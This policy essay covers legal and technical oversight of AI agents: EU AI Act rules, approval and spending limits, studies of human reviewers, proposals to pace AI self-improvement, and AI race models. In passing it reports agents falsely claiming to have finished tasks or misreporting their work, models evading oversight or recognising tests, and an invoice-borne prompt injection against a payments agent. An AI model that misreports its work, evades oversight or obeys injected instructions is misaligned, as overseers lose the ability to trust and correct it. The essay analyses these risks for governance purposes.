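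Autonomy alone is also a poor guide to danger. An agent that reads new legislation all night and writes summaries is highly autonomous but can do little damage. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) therefore adds a separate five-level scale for an agent's reach. The lowest level is a model that can only work on the text it receives, and the highest includes payments and other actions that are hard to undo. A company can lower a payments agent's reach without slowing it much by having it queue payments for a person to release.

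### Approval, bans and spending limits

The most direct legal tool is to require a person's approval before certain actions. For payments, these might be any transfer above €10,000, a first payment to a new supplier or a change of bank details. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking afterwards is not enough when an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk. It suggests pausing only the steps that depend on the approval, so the agent can continue with the rest.

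A law can also ban a use outright. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI that harmfully manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, whether or not anyone supervises it. A narrower approach is to ban dangerous combinations. In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority adopted a "rule of 2", which Nannini and colleagues describe. Without human oversight, an agent should not combine all of these:

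- reading material from untrusted sources
- access to sensitive data
- acting on its own in ways that affect people

A payments agent can easily break this rule. It reads invoices from strangers, sees bank details and sends money, so a fraudster could hide an instruction in an invoice and have the agent carry it out.

Limits on access and spending are probably the most dependable tool, because a bank or a separate program can enforce them whatever the model does. Nannini and colleagues warn that a model may have learned during training to evade oversight, so a written instruction to behave is not enough. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype that takes less than ten milliseconds to check each action against rules stored outside the model, and it refuses anything the rules don't expressly permit. The rules can still leave gaps. If payments under €500 need no approval, an agent can send forty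 payments of €499, so the company also needs a daily spending limit.

### Identifying agents and stopping them

One agent may hold the passwords for a company's email, customer records and bank account. Nannini and colleagues recommend giving an agent credentials only for the action it is about to take, and recording what it did, which permissions it had and what happened. When a payment goes wrong, investigators need to know which agent sent it and on whose authority. According to Joshi and colleagues, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its allies have also called for a durable record of each agent's actions and authority.

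A program other than the agent should keep the record of the agent's actions. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer system showed they had not. Identifying agents should also help the people they contact, such as a supplier who gets an email and can't tell whether an employee wrote it. The AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but this is hard to arrange for everyone an agent may contact.

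The Act also requires some systems to have a "stop" button or similar means of halting them in a safe state. This is harder than it sounds because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out, someone must specify the triggers for an automatic shutdown in advance, and reversing an agent's work requires a safe state to return to. If a manager stops a payments agent after 300 of 500 transfers, the money has gone and the accounts may not show which suppliers have been paid. A duty to keep an off switch should therefore include a duty to keep records that let staff take over.

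### Who pays when an agent causes harm?

Under liability rules, officials don't have to list every dangerous action in advance. But the law usually holds people responsible for what they could foresee and control, and both are harder with AI agents. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add that knowledge of the risks is divided between developers and customers. The developer knows the model's flaws but not how customers will use it, while customers know the job they are using it for but may not know the flaws.

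The EU is making such claims easier to win. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that courts will be able to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

For contracts, Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law that makes the user of an automated system responsible for its deals, unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in a way its user didn't intend. So a dentist whose agent orders 20 chairs instead of two probably has to pay, but probably doesn't if it orders 20,000, because the seller should have realised that the order was a mistake. However, a model law has no force until a country adopts it.

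American bank regulators' April 2026 guidance on the risks of using models excludes agentic AI, according to Joshi and colleagues, although each bank is still responsible for governing the agentic AI it uses. Liability also works badly if nobody can pay. Nannini and colleagues report that traditional insurers are using broad exclusions to reduce their coverage of AI, so someone harmed by a small company's agent might win in court and still recover little.

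### Does the EU's oversight rule fit agents?

Article 14 of the AI Act is the most developed legal rule on human oversight. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's existing definitions cover them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The main high-risk areas include employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The EU has postponed the duties in these areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028.

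The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not cover an ordinary payments agent. According to Nannini and colleagues, a finance agent becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness. An agent that scores loan applicants therefore needs human oversight under Article 14, but a payments agent may not need it, even if it could empty its owner's bank account.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a system it covers, usually the company that built the system, to make effective oversight possible. The people overseeing it must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They do not have to approve every action, because the Act requires what is "appropriate and proportionate".

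Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's human oversight requirement fits agents badly. It assumes that people can follow what a system is doing as it happens, but agents may work faster than anyone can read, and several may be working together. It also assumes that somebody can halt or reverse their actions. The Act also divides duties unevenly between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must assign competent staff, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige it to carry out the measures that the provider specified.

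Some critics go further and worry that required oversight may be incompatible with agents by definition, since agents are meant to act independently (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) answers that people can do much of the overseeing in advance, by deciding what an agent may do and when it must stop, and that this can satisfy Article 14. That reading of the law seems right, since the law requires people to be able to override the system but not to be present at each step. But limits set in advance don't cover dangers nobody foresaw, so someone still has to watch the agent and be able to intervene.

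### One reviewer, 2,000 actions an hour

Suppose a company's AI agents take 2,000 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one. The reviewer can check 120 an hour, or 6 percent of them, so checking every action would take 17 people working without a break. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that sending every action to a person would technically comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act but defeat its purpose.

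If only 2 percent of 2,000 actions an hour need approval, one reviewer has 40 to check. That takes 20 minutes at 30 seconds each, or the whole hour at 90 seconds each.

The result then depends on how well the company chooses the 40. Suppose ten of the 2,000 actions are harmful. If an automatic filter sends eight of them to the reviewer and she catches half, she stops four. If 17 tired people look at everything but notice only 14 percent of the harmful actions, they stop one or two. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and similarly finds that sending her more actions can make the system less safe, because each request pushes her towards approving the next one without thinking.

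### Do human reviewers catch machine errors?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the 14 percent figure. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They had to approve commands from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as ordinary users do. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

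Anthropic's automatic checker, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic was studying its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs. People protecting their own company's database might well do better. Still, real users approve 97 percent of such requests. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since most of the requests are surely harmless, but the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People seem to pay more attention when they have a real decision to make.

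*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, suggests why reviewers miss things. In it, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes had a hidden defect but passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident, because they ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem.

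*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people working with the agent got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In another task, one participant believed a log that showed three items added to an online order, when the agent had added two. The researchers then designed a clearer display. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

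Experience in the job doesn't seem to solve the problem. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received fair advice and others discriminatory advice, and both groups followed it in 55 percent of cases. The advice concerned single decisions, so the participants didn't even face the speed and volume of an AI agent's work.

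These results weaken the case for any law that treats a person's click as a safeguard. A reviewer with 30 seconds to decide can also become what one legal scholar calls a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she had no real chance of preventing. But the studies mostly test people who have to approve a stream of routine actions, or who get poor information about them, so they don't show that a rested specialist would miss a suspicious €2 million transfer.

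Regulators could check how well human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known errors to the review queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. It also suggests limiting each reviewer's workload and leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep their skills. A law could require companies to report the catch rate, which would be a better measure of their oversight than the number of reviewers they employ.

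### The case against full autonomy

In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues argued that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. According to Safin and Balta's summary, they argued that risks to people rise steadily with autonomy, and that semi-autonomous agents with meaningful human oversight offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives more reasons for limiting autonomy. Developers build agents to handle situations nobody planned for, so tests can't cover everything the agents might do. A mistake early in a task can spread through later steps, the agent may give a misleading account of what it did, and some of the damage may be permanent. A person who can intervene is the last protection against a failure nobody predicted. Going from partial to full autonomy removes that protection, often just to save some labour.

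The same paper also points to a difficulty with the recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee agents become less able to correct the work, because they rarely do it themselves and so lose the necessary skill and attention. A partly autonomous system could then become fully autonomous in practice, even with a person assigned to supervise it. They want developers to add deliberate pauses and clearer displays, and employers to rotate reviewers and give them practice. Those measures are worth trying, but a critic could use the same evidence to argue for automatic checks instead.

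Anthropic's results support that critic. Among coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Business customers who used auto mode also completed about 25 percent more code changes, although keen users may have been more productive anyway. If automatic checks work better than human ones, requiring human approval could cost money and make people less safe. But auto mode still blocks some actions and sometimes hands control back to the user, so the results support good automatic limits rather than no limits.

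A ban would also be hard to enforce, partly because autonomy is often a setting users can change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing file problems. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests for permission. Anyone with an open-weight model can do the same without a regulator seeing it.

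Competition creates similar pressure. A company that pays 17 reviewers will struggle to compete with one that pays none, and countries may worry that their industries will face the same disadvantage. Many companies have still been cautious. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 agent systems in use, and 68 percent of them ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This caution may not last now that a leading developer has made less human approval the default.

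These replies are strong against a general ban on autonomous agents but weaker against narrower limits. Approving 2 percent of actions costs the company in the example one salary. Banks, hospitals and power companies already have inspectors, who could check that a person or a tested automatic control screens irreversible actions before they are carried out. Starting with these institutions makes more sense than banning autonomy everywhere. Automated AI research is harder to limit because it happens inside the developer, where few outsiders can see it.

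### Will states accept limits on autonomous weapons?

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. They are a hard test of whether states will accept limits on autonomy, because a mistake can kill people but a government that restricts them may fear losing a war.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text. The governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

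The decision is progress because the governments will now have to argue over a text. But the experiments on reviewers suggest that requiring a person to approve each attack wouldn't be enough. An officer who has to approve a target every 30 seconds may do little better than Anthropic's testers, and the officer's mistakes would have far worse consequences. Useful rules would also have to limit how many decisions one person handles and give that person enough time and information to refuse.

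Governments may agree more easily to limits on civilian agents, because another country's civilian agents, such as accounting software, don't threaten them. The EU has already agreed to such limits. Recent American conduct is discouraging for limits on weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

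Nine days after the Geneva decision, an internal Pentagon memo set a target of 1 October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to start operating, as DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). The command could be running more than a year before the experts' deadline.

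## Can governments limit how fast AI improves itself?

An AI agent that does AI research can help build a more capable model before officials have dealt with the previous one. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems produce better AI systems, which then do the same.

People worry that AI could improve itself faster than governments can regulate it. If a developer needs twelve months to get from one model to the next when people do all the research, a new model that doubles the speed of research would cut the next wait to six months. If each successor doubles the speed again, the next ones take three months and then six weeks, and the whole series ends within two years. A regulator that needs six months to write a rule would soon be several models behind. Research may not speed up like this, because experiments still need chips and time, and good ideas may get harder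 to find. But METR's estimate for Anthropic this autumn was already close to the first doubling.

### How much of the research does AI do?

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

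*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff did each type, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no people). At AL4, AI leads, doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No work had reached AL5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work.

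So Claude was grading Claude, which is a good reason to want a second opinion. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't equal the gain in research speed. If the 26 percent measured researchers' time, and Claude did that work instantly while everything else went at the old pace, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed, AI would also have to help a lot with the work that people still lead. The rise since February is probably the more important finding, although some tasks may only just have moved from Claude collaborating to Claude leading.

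In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported, based on METR's tests of public models, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says AI does not yet come up with the best ideas or run a research programme, but it does help turn an idea into something that works, with suggestions the human researcher had missed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*).

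### The limits on offer

Several developers have asked for a slower pace. Dario Amodei's essay *We must pace the frontier* called for a coordinated slowdown. Altman and Brockman want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at what they called a real competitive cost, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer, but Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that 2027 is when governments will have to write a safe limit on AI development into law.

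According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Officials would still have to choose the limit and decide how to measure it.

California's legislators were more specific. On 7 December, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that it covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) puts the number of companies it targets at five. Its main tools are:

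- a cap on the share of a developer's computing power that goes to frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents
- a delay after a model's weights last changed, during which the developer may train it, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier research
- a minimum share of computing power for reducing risks
- monthly reports on how the developer uses its computing power, which an independent body would verify

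The state's emergency services office would set the numbers and adjust the caps every quarter. The cap and the delay would start on 1 April 2027. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January, most of it could not take effect until about 15 months after that date. Lifland and colleagues are enthusiastic about SB 27, though they have advised one of its sponsors.

A companion bill, AB 1, would require developers to assess dangers such as recursive self-improvement before using a model internally or releasing it. The same state office could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*), which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as temporary and aimed at self-improving AI.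 California has passed none of these bills, and a federal law that overrides state rules could still block them.

### Does a coding agent count?

Lawmakers who want to ban recursive self-improvement have to define where it starts. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or letting the agent run experiments and select the best results, would count. He isn't sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition.

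In January, a hypothetical engineer at a frontier developer has an agent fix a bug that slows training by 2 percent. By April, the agent tests 200 training settings overnight and she picks the best. In July, it picks the best itself and starts the next batch. In October, it chooses which questions to study, and the results are used to build the model that will replace it.

Most people who fear recursive self-improvement are thinking of the October case, but on a strict reading the January fix counts too, because it helped produce the next model, which will be better at fixing bugs. How much a ban would cover therefore depends heavily on where the law draws the line. By Anthropic's figures, a ban on AI collaborating in AI research would cover more than 90 percent of the company's research and development, while a ban on AI doing it without people would cover none. A ban on AI leading the research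 would cover 26 percent, and the company could dispute every grade with the regulator.

It seems better to count the coding agent as automation but not to make the law depend on that label. SB 27's cap avoids the label by counting the computing power used for research, no matter who directs the work. The delay still depends on what "automate" means, so a court might have to decide whether the January bug fix is allowed.

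### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki proposed a limit that avoids the definition. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. To test it, researchers give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* it assigns to each correct token. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and perplexity is e to the power of the loss.

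If a model gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the individual losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69. The average loss is 0.92, so the perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other numbers follow from them.

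| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, which Pachocki expects |

Cutting the loss by 0.01 lowers perplexity by only 1 percent. But because the probabilities of individual tokens multiply, the same cut raises the model's probability for the whole correct text of a 1,000-token program by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

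In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining and that other methods mostly put it to use. Surprising new abilities therefore tend to follow improvements in prediction. A test of prediction works the same way whether people or agents designed the model, so the regulator wouldn't have to decide whether the coding agent counts.

He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a replacement for today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down. He admits he doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and that developers may not be testing for them. This uncertainty is a decent argument for stopping first, but it also means nobody can say why the limit should be 0.70 rather than 0.72.

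### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is a far better gauge than total training compute but objects to relying on it as a limit.

Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, has brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 had a higher loss of about 0.902 but scored 149. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

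His second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse without weakening the resulting model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. An auditor would catch that trick, but subtler ones, such as training for a slightly different goal, might be hard to tell from honest research.

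Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous than pretraining. This is the most serious objection, because even an honest developer would have that incentive.

The companies' scores also aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. If two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 760, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.76 per token and the one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.61. Each company also tests on its own code. Scoring every model per character on the same text would fix most of this, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could create such a test fairly easily.

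In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the capability of open-weight reasoning models at a fixed perplexity still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit that everyone obeyed could at most halve the speed of progress. Developers that could no longer improve pretraining would also put more effort into other improvements. Even so, half speed would be a real slowdown, and Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its flaws.

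### Is progress seven times faster?

Two days after OpenAI published its record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The faster rate of improvement matters to regulators. A developer with a loss of 0.76 would take almost three years to reach 0.70 at the older rate, but less than five months at the 2026 rate. At the faster rate, loss would fall by 0.23 over the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect, as much as it did between GPT-3.5 and the model behind the mathematics results.

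But the 2026 rate may not last. A LessWrong commenter in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. Greg Brockman had described a model from around March in similar terms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also cites the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

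The backlog explains the sevenfold figure well enough that the figure is only weak evidence of AI speeding up research. If OpenAI was only catching up, its progress should slow again in 2027. A regulator can't wait that long, but it could set a limit and review it every few months, as SB 27 proposes.

### What should a law limit?

A law could limit the inputs to research, the capability of the resulting model, or how much of the research AI does.

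| What the law limits | How a developer could evade it | Harmless work it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research | Hide chips, or record research as customer service or safety work | Safety research that also makes models more capable |
| Measured capability, such as loss | Make the score look worse, or rely on reinforcement learning | A model that predicts text very well but has no dangerous abilities |
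| AI's share of the research | Have people approve work they haven't read, or split human tasks to raise their count | Agents that fix bugs or test safeguards |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) contains the best-developed plan for limiting inputs. A developer would log every job on its chips and classify each one by whether it makes AI more capable, and an independent auditor would check the results. In the paper's illustration, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for work that makes AI more capable. A cap of 15 percent would cut that by about three-quarters, but the company could use the spare chips to serve paying customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by a year. They say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

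A percentage cap lets a company do twice as much research if it doubles its chips. Efficiency gains also weaken the cap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years. At that rate, efficiency gains would offset a three-quarters cut in training compute in a little over two years. Capped research would presumably find improvements more slowly, so the cap might remain effective for longer.

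SB 27's delay on internal use targets the feedback loop directly, but a developer could keep using its previous model, which may be nearly as good. Dwarkesh Patel has proposed a stricter version, in which developers must release a model before using it for their own research. Mowshowitz fears this would create perverse incentives, presumably because a company in a hurry would have a reason to release a model early. Lorica doubts that months of public use would reveal what a model might do with access to a developer's training systems.

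Limiting AI's share of the research most directly addresses people's main fear, losing control of the process. It is also the hardest limit to enforce, because tired reviewers approve almost anything. Anthropic's systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and about 50 of the most urgent go to a person, according to IT之家. People required to lead the research could easily end up only signing off on it.

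A cap on computing power looks like the best first step, because chips leave records and an auditor can count them. A shared test of loss would help show whether the cap was working. Neither measure would do much about a developer that found a far more efficient way to train, so officials would still need assessors inside the company.

### Is slowing down worth it?

The main argument for pacing is that people need time. In *Pacing will look great in most worlds*, Iyer (2026) quotes Amodei, who sees a strong chance of "at least an extra year or two" for work on safety. Under Amodei's plan, each side would slow itself while the United States blocks theft and shipments of materials to China. Some supporters of fast progress also favor pacing, for their own reasons. Rao (2026) sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

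But limiting how fast AI improves has drawbacks. Altman and Brockman say AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases and defend against cyber threats, and a slowdown would delay some of that work. Foreign developers would not have to obey a Californian cap, and some are only months behind. Officials may also set the limits at the wrong level. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but says he would not have supported such a bill a year ago, because he would have feared that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. Lorica prefers to rely on existing laws, with short delays for safety testing.

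Limits could also lead to a jump in capabilities later. Researchers would keep finding better methods during a slowdown, even if they couldn't use all of them, and those methods could be put to use if the limit ended or someone stole them. Larsen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the delay is still worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good.

Iyer worries more that slowing development could create false confidence. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so an industry that slowed down could report good safety results for years and then fail badly. In one set of tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If that trend continues, an extra year of the same tests won't help much.

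The value of a slowdown therefore depends on how close recursive self-improvement is and whether researchers can use the extra time. If it could begin in 2027, as one of SB 27's sponsors thinks possible, a year's delay would be very valuable. If the recent acceleration was mostly OpenAI catching up, a strict cap would sacrifice a year of useful progress for much less benefit. Governments could require verified reports of computing use before settling that question. Reporting would be much less burdensome than a cap, and if officials later needed a cap, auditors would already know how to check compliance.

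## Does knowing a rival's capabilities make a race safer?

A developer that slows down lets its rivals catch up, so how cautious it can be depends partly on how far ahead it is. A leader can take its time if it knows that nobody is close, but may start cutting corners if it learns that a rival is right behind. Which effect is stronger in formal models of technology races depends on the models' assumptions about the race.

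### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster equally bad for everyone.

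A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. At enmity 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader chooses safety *s*, and the laggard has two options:

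- It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the laggard.
- It can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, which is worth almost *s* − *d*.

The laggard stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader has no reason to be less safe than this, because that would only make a disaster more likely. So the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, as Armstrong and colleagues report.

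With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to the laggard, compared with 0.4 for staying behind, so it would overtake. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader could be completely safe.

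Greater enmity also reduces safety. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the team with the 0.3 lead cuts its safety from 0.6 to 0.4, even though no team's technology has changed.

### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They assumed each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means capability matters more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to two races between two teams.

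| Race | Chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Maximum capability 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own capabilities nor its rival's has an even chance of winning without cutting corners, so cutting them could easily ruin a victory it would have had. Once a team knows it is weak, it has much less to lose, because it can probably win only by taking risks. When both teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the danger comes when they are closely matched, which happens often enough in the first race to make full openness the worst of the three conditions.

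In the second race, openness is safer than private knowledge. A team that knows only its own capability never chooses a safety level above about a third, while a leader who can see a large gap may choose to be almost completely safe. In their abstract, Armstrong and colleagues say simply that more knowledge means more danger, but in the text they acknowledge this exception, which occurs when enmity is low and cutting corners makes a big difference to who wins.

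Adding teams makes an open race more dangerous. Going from two teams to five raises the figure in the first row from 42 percent to 67 percent. The paper therefore suggests encouraging teams to merge. It also suggests building trust and sharing discoveries to reduce enmity.

Total ignorance was more realistic in 2013, when researchers knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers test their models constantly and can't return to that ignorance. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns, where each side knows its own capability and the only difference is whether it also knows the other's.

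### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this model but drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. Because research involves luck, a higher score now only improves a state's chances. A state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race.

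With a score lead of 0.1, the leader has a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and over 99 percent when it is 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the model reduces to the older one.

Public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer when decisiveness is low. Cutting corners then adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even states that know they are close have less reason to do it. States that know only their own capability reduce their risk-taking more slowly as decisiveness falls, because a weak state still expects to have to gamble. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

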